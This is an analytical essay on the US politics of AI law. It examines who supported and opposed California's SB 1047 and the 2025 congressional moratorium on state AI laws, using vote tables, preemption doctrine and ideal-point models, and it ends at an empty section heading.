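# Cross-ideological coalitions in US fights over AI law: SB 1047 and federal preemption

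## The question, the two bills and how legislators' ideology is measured

Since 2024, American politicians have fought over whether the law should restrain the companies that build the most capable AI models, and whether the states or Congress should write that law. The two central proposals were SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of advanced AI, and a 2025 plan in Congress, usually called the moratorium, to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Party is normally a good guide to where an American politician stands on regulating business, but it was a poor guide on these two proposals.

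Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047 as "more harmful than helpful", in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also opposed it. Labor unions backed the bill, and so did Elon Musk, who had his own AI company and called his decision "a tough call", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. A year later Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both opposed the moratorium. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists union leaders and religious conservatives on the same side. In 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that Bannon had endorsed a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centers. What predicts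 a politician's position on AI?

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), the bill would have required their developers to publish and follow a safety plan, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

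The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI (wording from the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*). House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1.

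SB 1047 was about how strict AI rules should be, while the moratorium was about who may write them, and a politician's position on one does not necessarily predict their position on the other. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted her state to stay lightly regulated. But she also wrote an open letter asking the US Senate to drop the moratorium, because it would have undone a Texas law protecting children.

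### Who may regulate AI

States can regulate AI without federal permission because they hold the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. They have used it while Congress has done little. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them put specific duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI systems, and those come from 12 states, far fewer than the fifty different regimes that supporters of a national standard describe.

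Congress can override such laws because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption, and Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. It is implied when courts infer it because federal rules already cover the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress means to leave the states' traditional powers alone unless it clearly says otherwise, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. Writing a ban into the statute is therefore a surer way to stop state AI laws than relying on implied preemption.

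How much a preemptive law leaves to the states depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed with stricter rules, while a ceiling is a national standard that they may not exceed. Suppose Congress required every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models, usually defined in law by the computing power or money spent on training it) to publish a safety plan, and a state also required an outside audit. The audit rule would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress can also write a savings clause, which exempts chosen kinds of state law, such as rules on child safety, from preemption. Much of the bargaining over preemption is about these clauses.

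The moratorium removed state rules and put no federal ones in their place. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that this strained the limits of preemption because the text barred state law whether or not it conflicted with federal law, and because it invited a challenge under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The point about conflict is weaker, since express preemption does not require one. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act has since 1978 kept states from regulating air fares, which the federal government no longer sets either.

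Outside the courts, the argument over preemption is old. Adkins and colleagues write that supporters of broad preemption want uniform national rules and expert federal regulators, while opponents want room for states to experiment and officials who answer more directly to voters. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports that the moratorium's backers argued for uniformity and said a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework. The moratorium was awkward for the many conservatives who want both light regulation and strong states, because they had to choose between the two.

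### How a ban on state laws fits into a budget bill

In practice, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can prolong debate until three-fifths of the senators vote to end it. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* describes the steps. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees draft the changes, and the budget committees combine them into a bill. Senate debate ends after 20 hours, but senators may keep voting on amendments, in what is called a "vote-a-rama", before the final vote. In 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats, enough to pass the package without Democrats, but Vice President J.D. Vance had to break a tie, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

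The Byrd rule limits this shortcut by letting any senator object to matter that is "extraneous" to the budget. Under two of the rule's six tests, a provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, so the minority party can usually hold the majority to it. A flat ban on state AI laws would have little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, recast it as a condition that states had to meet to receive certain federal broadband money.

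It is therefore hard to infer legislators' views on the moratorium from their votes. House members could vote only on the whole package, not on the moratorium alone. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the package and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, the 99 members who voted to strike the provision included Cruz himself. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, holds that the provision failed because of the form reconciliation had forced on it, not because almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. It is surely right that opposition was not so widespread, since Cruz soon pledged to bring the idea back, but it is less clear whether another procedure would have saved the provision.

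### Party, ideology and a single vote

A legislator's party, ideology and position on a bill are different things that are easily confused. Party is the label a politician runs under, while left-right ideology is a place on a scale from liberal to conservative. A position on one bill may come from ideology, but also from party discipline, a large employer in the district or dislike of one clause. Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047, for example, although she and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, were both San Francisco Democrats.

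Political scientists usually estimate ideology from roll-call votes, in which each legislator's choice is recorded by name. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. Voteview's *About the project* compares its output to a road map on which legislators with more similar voting records are closer together. The method finds the arrangement that best accounts for who voted with whom, without using any labels for which bills are liberal. In the modern Congress, that arrangement is mostly a line with Democrats at one end and Republicans at the other, which researchers then call left-right ideology.

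Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, give a simple version of the mathematics. Each legislator *u* has a position *x*ᵤ on the line, called an ideal point. Each bill *d* has a polarity *a*, which is how sharply it divides the two ends, and a popularity *b*. The probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = σ(*x*ᵤ*a* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a typical conservative is at *x* = 1 and a typical liberal is at *x* = −1, then on a divisive bill with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the conservative votes yes with probability 0.88 and the liberal with probability 0.12. On a popular bill with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 3, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.94. A vote on such a bill, like the Senate's 99–1 vote, reveals almost nothing about a legislator's ideology.

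With one number per legislator, Gerrish and Blei's model gets 98% of individual votes right for the House of 2009–2010, although they estimated the positions from those same votes. It does worse for some legislators. For Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who opposed military engagements abroad, it gets 80% right. He voted consistently on foreign policy, but not in the way his place on the line implied. Gerrish and Blei therefore let each legislator's position shift by issue, so that *x* becomes *x* + *z*, with a separate *z* for health, taxation and so on. On a bill honoring AmeriCorps, the national service program, the single score got 31 of 408 votes wrong, and the adjusted model got one wrong.

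In an AI example with invented numbers, two Republicans both stand at *x* = 1, and the bill is a moratorium with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. One of them distrusts technology companies and has an adjustment of *z* = −2 on AI. That Republican's effective position is −1, and the chance of a yes vote falls from 0.88 to 0.12. But researchers can estimate *z* only from earlier votes on the same issue, and a new issue has few.

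A single score is also open to doubt when the far left and the far right vote together. The usual models treat a no vote on a Democratic bill as a sign of conservatism, but a legislator may also vote no because the bill doesn't go far enough. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, Fowler and Lewis (2026) report that a standard model ranked the six members of the "Squad", a group of outspoken progressives that includes Ocasio-Cortez, between the 56th and the 187th most liberal in the House of 2021–2022. Fowler and Lewis then allowed for protest votes, in which a member of the majority party votes no on something that at least 90% of the party supports, despite preferring it to the status quo. After that correction, the six were among the seven most liberal members. The distortion is smaller in NOMINATE.

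Scores are even less reliable within a party. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) notes that measures built from votes, donations and campaign platforms agree strongly on who is a Democrat or a Republican, but only weakly on which of two Democrats is more liberal. This makes the scores less useful here, because the fights over SB 1047 and the moratorium divided the parties internally. Many of the people involved also have no roll-call score, including Musk and Bannon, who have never sat in a legislature. Pelosi has, but she had no vote on SB 1047 because it was a state bill.

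AI may also be too new for the usual cues to work. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, argue that early state AI bills could draw support from both parties because neither was yet identified with the issue, and that partisanship grows as AI becomes linked to issues on which the parties already have fixed positions. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, write that the Republican turn toward economic nationalism and criticism of corporations may weaken the expectation that conservatives oppose regulation.

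A cruder measure avoids ideology scores altogether. Party difference is the share of Democrats voting yes minus the share of Republicans voting yes, ignoring the sign:

party difference = |D − R|

If 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans vote yes, the party difference is |0.9 − 0.3| = 0.6. A value of 0 means the parties voted yes at the same rate, and 1 means every Democrat opposed every Republican. The measure is 0 when everybody votes yes, but also when each party splits evenly, which is the pattern a cross-party coalition would produce. The vote to strike the moratorium scores about 0.02 because the only dissenter was a Republican. That figure alone doesn't show whether legislators agreed or just followed the majority.

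### Three answers

The oldest answer is that politicians divide by left-right ideology, with liberals favoring rules for AI companies and conservatives resisting them, as they do with other businesses. A second answer is that they divide over populism, so a politician's position depends on whether he or she sees technology companies and their owners as a powerful elite from which ordinary people need protection. Politicians on both the left and the right can hold that view. The last answer is that politicians protect the industries, donors and voters they depend on, and the powers of their own office.

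One act can fit several of these answers. When 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium, they were guarding their own powers, but their talk of protecting citizens would also have suited a populist. Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 makes it easier to tell the answers apart, because her liberal record points toward support for the bill, while the interests of San Francisco, home to several of the leading AI companies, point toward opposition.

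## Who supported and who opposed California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before sending it to Governor Newsom in September, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. People who took a side in May were therefore judging a rather different bill from those who did so in late August.

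### What the final bill required

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. No publicly known model was yet that large, according to a letter by Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the letter among the official analyses. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, which means training it further on new data, also counted as a developer, but only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, while the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

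The developer's duties all concerned what the bill called "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a human would have been a serious crime. Harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

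Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a copy without trade secrets or security details. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an outside auditor had to check compliance every year, and developers had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

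The shutdown rule caused much argument about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) so that anyone can download and run the model. Legislators narrowed the rule in the final text to cover only copies under the developer's control, which excluded copies that others had downloaded. But developers' testing still had to account for what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. The testing and care duties were harder for open developers to meet because, unlike companies that keep their weights private, they could not block someone who misused the model, and they could not recall the weights once published.

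The bill let the Attorney General sue a developer that violated it. If the violation had injured somebody, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. The Attorney General could also seek a court order against a developer, and the text did not require harm for this.

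The bill protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state. It barred developers from retaliating against them or using contracts to stop them from reporting, and required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The whistleblower protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and covered warnings about models too small to meet the bill's thresholds.

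### What legislators changed in August

The August amendments mainly changed who would enforce the bill and when. Earlier versions would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would receive developers' safety certifications and could charge them fees. Executives who signed false certifications would have risked prosecution for perjury. The amendments removed the division and replaced the certifications with statements to the Attorney General that carried no perjury penalty. They also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care.

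Another change, a new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, helped people who build on open models. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes it as a concession to open-source advocates. But one requirement became tougher: yearly audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, according to the marked-up digest that CalMatters reproduces.

The AI company Anthropic told legislators in July that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It mainly asked them to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. The amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted, and on August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Some existing supporters liked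 the amended bill less. One told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened the bill, but still wanted it to pass.

Main opponents such as OpenAI, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce stayed opposed despite the concessions. Two Democratic legislators went from supporting the bill to opposing it. State Senator Josh Becker voted for it in May and against it in August, and Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin supported it in committee in June and opposed it on the floor. If their main objection had been the bill's severity, the concessions should have made them more favorable to it.

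### How the parties voted

A California bill needs votes from a majority of all members in each chamber, which is 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members. Not voting therefore has the same effect on the result as voting no, but the legislator avoids going on record against the bill. The table counts non-voters separately. It also shows the difference between the parties both among members who voted and among all members, with non-voters counted as not having supported the bill.

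| Vote | Democrats: yes, no, not voting | Republicans: yes, no, not voting | Party difference among voters | Party difference among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 21 (32–1) | 30, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 5 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Assembly, August 28 (48–16) | 46, 7, 9 | 2, 9, 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Senate, August 29 (30–9) | 29, 1, 1 | 1, 8, 0 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The names used for the Senate figures come from the analyses on the CalMatters page, and those for the Assembly figures come from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Assembly figures differ from the 41 to 9 reported by Fortune (2024), probably because members can add their votes after the roll closes. Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil counts as a Democrat in May and a Republican in August because she changed parties over the summer. Plural Policy's *Vote on SR 96* (2024) lists her as a Democrat in June.

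Support looked nearly unanimous in the May vote because five of the eight Republicans did not vote. Of the other three, two voted aye and Shannon Grove voted no, so the party difference of 0.33 among members who voted depends on three Republican votes. Among all members, the difference was already 0.69.

Republican opposition had become open by August. All five Republican senators who had not voted in May now voted no, and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh changed her yes to a no. Scott Wilk was the only Republican senator who voted for the bill both times. Republicans on the Assembly committees also moved from abstaining to voting no. All three on the privacy committee declined to vote on June 18, one of the three on the judiciary committee voted no on July 2, and three of the four on the appropriations committee voted no on August 15.

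This happened while the bill was becoming weaker, which is hard to explain if Republicans were judging only its contents. Publicity may be a better explanation. In spring SB 1047 was one of many technology bills in Sacramento, and by August companies, members of Congress and national newspapers were arguing about it. That would fit the growing partisanship that Jacobson and colleagues expect. But one bill is weak evidence, and some Republicans may have opposed SB 1047 from the start and abstained because their votes would not have changed the outcome.

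### The supporters and their reasons

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from his office, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do. LAist reported that in the year before the vote, major AI companies had made voluntary agreements with the White House and several foreign governments to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Wiener argued that companies could abandon such voluntary promises whenever they wanted.

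Three organizations sponsored the bill for quite different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was worried about catastrophe and warned legislators in a letter that the next generation of models might have dangerous new capabilities. The fund is the political arm of a San Francisco research group that organized a 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice stressed that the rules followed practices the leading companies already used and would not burden small firms.

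Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, works on economic inequality and based its argument on corporate power. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed. Its director, Teri Olle, said after the final vote that the state had to hold "Big Tech" to account for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". This was a populist argument for a bill whose text is mostly about weapons and cyberattacks. It fit the spring version better than the final text, which dropped a requirement that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices and a ban on their discriminating between customers.

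The official lists also show support from the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), a council of iron workers, and the progressive group Indivisible. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, asked Newsom to sign the bill, as did more than 100 film and television artists in an open letter in September. The artists wrote that the bill was meant to protect everybody, not just people in their own profession, and it indeed did nothing about copyright, digital copies of actors, wages or layoffs. Apart from the whistleblower rules, the unions' members had little to gain from it. The unions may have wanted a precedent for regulating AI companies or shared the sponsors' fears.

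The best-known scientists who supported the bill were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton, who had left Google the year before, said in Wiener's press release that he still believed AI could save lives through medicine, but that addressing its risks required "legislation with real teeth". More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employers opposed the bill.

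Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, endorsed the bill in late August. He wrote that he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years, the way governments regulate any product that may endanger the public. The bill would probably have covered his company xAI, which was training large models. His motives may have been mixed, since he was in a legal fight with OpenAI, one of the bill's main opponents.

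### The opponents and their reasons

The last official analysis, with positions verified in October 2024, lists 43 supporting organizations and more than 150 opposing ones. The counts are a poor measure of the balance of opinion, because most of the opponents were small startups. Many of them had received money from Y Combinator, a San Francisco investor in young companies that is also on the opposing list and had organized a joint letter from founders. The lists also aren't perfectly reliable, since the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on both.

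In a letter to Wiener dated August 21, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued mainly that Congress should regulate the security risks of frontier models. He also argued that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers and founders out of California. Wiener agreed, as MultiState reports, that a federal law would be better, but he said the state had to act while Congress did nothing. He also pointed out that moving out of the state would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. That seems right for the companies the bill covered, though investors might still have seen the state as less friendly.

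Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its most capable models, told legislators that the bill would discourage such releases by making developers responsible for uses they could not foresee or control. The August amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it, since developers still had to consider what others might do with a model. Wiener's side thought a responsible company should do this before a release it could not reverse.

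Google also opposed the bill, and trade associations it belonged to made the most detailed arguments against it. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of them, argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that its requirements were vague and perhaps technically impossible to meet. The coalition also wanted to wait for federal standards. President Biden had already ordered companies to notify the government when they trained certain powerful models, and a federal agency was writing guidelines for testing them. Encode Justice, which supported the bill, cited the same order as proof that such models were already a matter of national security.

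Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 1047 would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Assembly staff disagreed, writing that the requirements were "not onerous" and were the least that Californians should expect of an industry that claimed to have their interests at heart.

Venture investors were especially active, including Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill and argued that legal risk for model developers would spread to the startups that build on their models. Few startups would have had direct duties under the bill because of its $100 million threshold. The indirect risk was a more serious concern, because startups that rely on free open models would be worse off if Meta stopped publishing them, though how likely Meta was to stop is guesswork.

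Scientists were also divided. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August that the bill would harm academic research and open models without addressing present problems such as bias and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, argued that a general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe, and that the law should govern what people do with it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought fears of catastrophe were wildly premature. The disagreement with Hinton and Bengio was partly about how soon AI might be able to cause a disaster, and partly about whether policing uses alone can prevent one, since a single malicious user could be enough if a model can help make a weapon.

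### Why Democrats in Sacramento and Washington disagreed

On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones such as misinformation and discrimination. They also wrote that methods for testing AI models were too immature to put into law, and that the bill would damage open-source development and California's economy. Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the next day. London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, is also on the official list of opponents.

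In the legislature, by contrast, 75 of 93 Democrats voted for the bill in August. Geography is the obvious explanation for the difference. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi and Breed represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Becker, the only Democratic state senator to vote no, also came from Silicon Valley, as did Evan Low, one of the seven Assembly Democrats who voted no.

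But geography does not explain many of these positions. Wiener represented San Francisco, and both of the city's Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for his bill. So did Marc Berman, whose Assembly district around Palo Alto overlapped with Becker's. Several signers of the letter, including Barragán and Correa, came from parts of southern California without a large concentration of AI companies.

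The offices the members held may matter more. A member of Congress who thinks AI needs national rules has a reason to object when a state goes first, and Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the federal agency writing AI testing standards. A state legislator was choosing between a California law and probably no law at all. Low and Luz Rivas, another Assembly Democrat who voted no, were running that year for the House seats that Eshoo and Cárdenas were giving up. Their votes fit an explanation based on office or ambition, but two candidates are far too few to establish it.

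The contrast between the two groups is also easy to exaggerate. Nine of California's 40 House Democrats, including Pelosi, publicly opposed the bill, and most of the others took no public position. House members never had to vote on it, so it is impossible to know whether a majority of the 40 agreed with Lofgren or with Wiener. In the state Assembly, 16 of the 62 Democrats voted against the bill or did not vote.

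### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or made important decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large system. He said California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, but he wanted rules with better scientific support and asked Li and other experts to help develop them.

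Newsom's reasons are hard to reconcile. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is to cover more models, which would have put duties on many of the startups he wanted to protect. The objection about high-risk settings is more coherent, but it misses the bill's purpose. A model might help somebody design a biological weapon through an ordinary chat window, which nobody would have classified as a high-risk setting.

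Supporters of the bill attributed the veto to lobbying by companies and investors. The timing and wording of the veto give this some support. Industry opposition was intense in the weeks before the decision, leading Democrats had publicly asked for a veto, and Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings was close to what the Chamber of Commerce had been telling legislators since the summer. The opening of his veto message also suggests that he was considering the industry's place in the state's economy.

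Lobbying probably strengthened a reluctance Newsom already had and gave him respectable arguments for it, but this evidence does not show what he would have done if the industry had not lobbied. He had warned against overregulating AI in May, months before the campaign peaked. In September he signed other bills that put duties on technology companies, including one that required large online platforms to deal with deceptive election deepfakes. A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier models.

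The legislature could have overridden Governor Gavin Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes but the Assembly with only 48, and legislators did not attempt an override.

### Was the bill a plot by large AI companies?

Some critics of SB 1047 suspected regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Chamber of Progress told legislators that an early version of the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Anthropic's qualified support and Musk's endorsement later seemed to fit this suspicion.

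OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, even though they were the incumbents with the most to gain from a law that burdened smaller competitors, so the claim that incumbents wanted the bill for that purpose is wrong. Chamber of Progress itself received funding from Google and Meta. Anthropic did not ask for the bill and spent July trying to weaken it. The $100 million threshold also spared small companies, and some AI startups, including Elicit and Imbue, supported the bill. Economic Security California Action backed it to limit the power of the largest companies.

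A law can favor large companies even if none of them wanted it, because a rich company can more easily pay for auditors and lawyers than a newcomer that has just become subject to the law. If SB 1047 had also made Meta stop publishing its models, companies that sell access to private models would have lost a free competitor. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, warned of a related danger in CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill was meant to start for researchers and startups. If the cluster depended on private donations, the institute said, the money would probably come from the companies that the bill regulated and might give them influence over the cluster.

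### Did the bill set left against right?

Legislators divided over SB 1047 largely along party lines, more than the publicity around the bill would suggest. In the final Senate vote, 97% of voting Democrats and 11% of voting Republicans supported it. Organizations tended to divide the same way. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and the political arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes conservative bills in state legislatures, opposed the bill, while the labor union SEIU and the progressive group Indivisible supported it.

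But Democratic votes alone exceeded the required majority in both chambers, so Republicans could not have stopped the bill. The people who mattered most to its defeat, including Pelosi and Newsom, were also Democrats. The left-right scale therefore explains little about why the bill failed, although it predicts most of the votes in the legislature.

On August 28, the same day it voted on SB 1047, the Assembly also gave final approval to AB 2655, an election deepfake bill that Newsom later signed. All 59 Democrats who voted on AB 2655 supported it and all eight Republicans who voted opposed it, according to the names in the Assembly's journal. The vote on SB 1047 was less partisan, with a party difference of 0.69 compared with 1.0 for AB 2655.

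All seven Assembly Democrats who voted against SB 1047 voted for the deepfake bill. Becker and Irwin had also written AI bills that year. Becker's required companies to help people detect AI-generated content, and Irwin's required developers to publish information about their training data. These Democrats were willing to regulate technology companies, including AI developers, but would not support SB 1047, with its duties to prevent catastrophes that had not yet happened.

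## How the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was defeated

When OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 in 2024, they argued that Congress should set the rules for AI. The following year, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI but put off writing federal rules.

### The House's ten-year ban

Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" that would limit burdensome new state and federal AI rules. His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. At a Senate hearing a year later, Ted Cruz credited the same law with helping the early internet economy grow, then asked the witnesses, including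 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft, whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was unsure what a learning period meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great to him, and the other witnesses agreed.

The precedent was weaker than Cruz suggested, because the 1998 law restricted taxes but still let states prosecute online fraud and protect children on the internet. Congress also kept extending the tax ban and made it permanent in 2016, which gave opponents a reason to doubt that a pause on AI laws would be temporary.

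Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first text of the moratorium on May 11, 2025, a few days after Cruz's hearing. It would have suspended any state or city law regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The last term could cover a lot of ordinary software, such as programs that screen job applicants. Guthrie put the ban in the same section as a plan to buy AI systems for the federal government. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP thought this was meant to help defend the ban against a challenge under the Byrd rule, since Republicans could argue that conflicting state laws would interfere with federal purchases.

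Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the ban an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). He offered an amendment to remove it, which the committee rejected 29 to 24. Every Democrat voted for the amendment, and every Republican who voted opposed it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the ban but said Congress had to write a national law and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years".

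House Republicans narrowed the moratorium slightly before the floor vote. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that, after consulting consumer protection groups, they exempted state laws with criminal penalties so that states could still prosecute people for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The exemption would not have saved a law like SB 1047, which relied on civil suits by the state Attorney General.

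Two California politicians who had opposed SB 1047 still wanted states to be able to pass AI laws. Luz Rivas, who had voted against SB 1047 in the state Assembly before joining Congress, tried to get the moratorium removed before the House voted, but the Rules Committee turned her down. Josh Becker, a Silicon Valley state senator who had turned against SB 1047, later told The Markup that the moratorium's defeat preserved California's ability to lead on consumer protection.

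### The House vote on the whole budget package

The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with the moratorium in it, on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), every yes vote came from a Republican, while two Republicans and all 212 Democrats who voted were opposed, and one Republican voted "present". The parties' yes rates differed by 99 percentage points, but the vote was mostly about taxes, health care and support for President Trump. Andy Harris, the Republican who voted "present", cited the deficit and Medicaid as his reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'* reports that two more Republicans missed the vote by accident.

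A member's vote on a package reveals only how they judge the package as a whole. A Republican who badly wants the tax cuts will vote yes even if they somewhat dislike the moratorium.

On July 3, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, the House voted on the package again and passed it by 218 to 214. Inside Privacy reports that two Republicans and all the Democrats voted no, which is almost the same division as in May. Removing the moratorium seems to have changed very few House votes, if any, but the comparison is rough because the Senate had changed other parts of the package too.

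The moratorium may have mattered enough to Marjorie Taylor Greene to change her vote. On June 3, twelve days after voting for the package, she wrote that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The package passed 215–214, so her no would have defeated it unless party leaders had found another vote. She also threatened to vote against the final package if the Senate kept the moratorium in it, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Her statement raises the possibility that some of the other 214 Republicans who voted yes did not know about the provision either.

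### Cruz's broadband version

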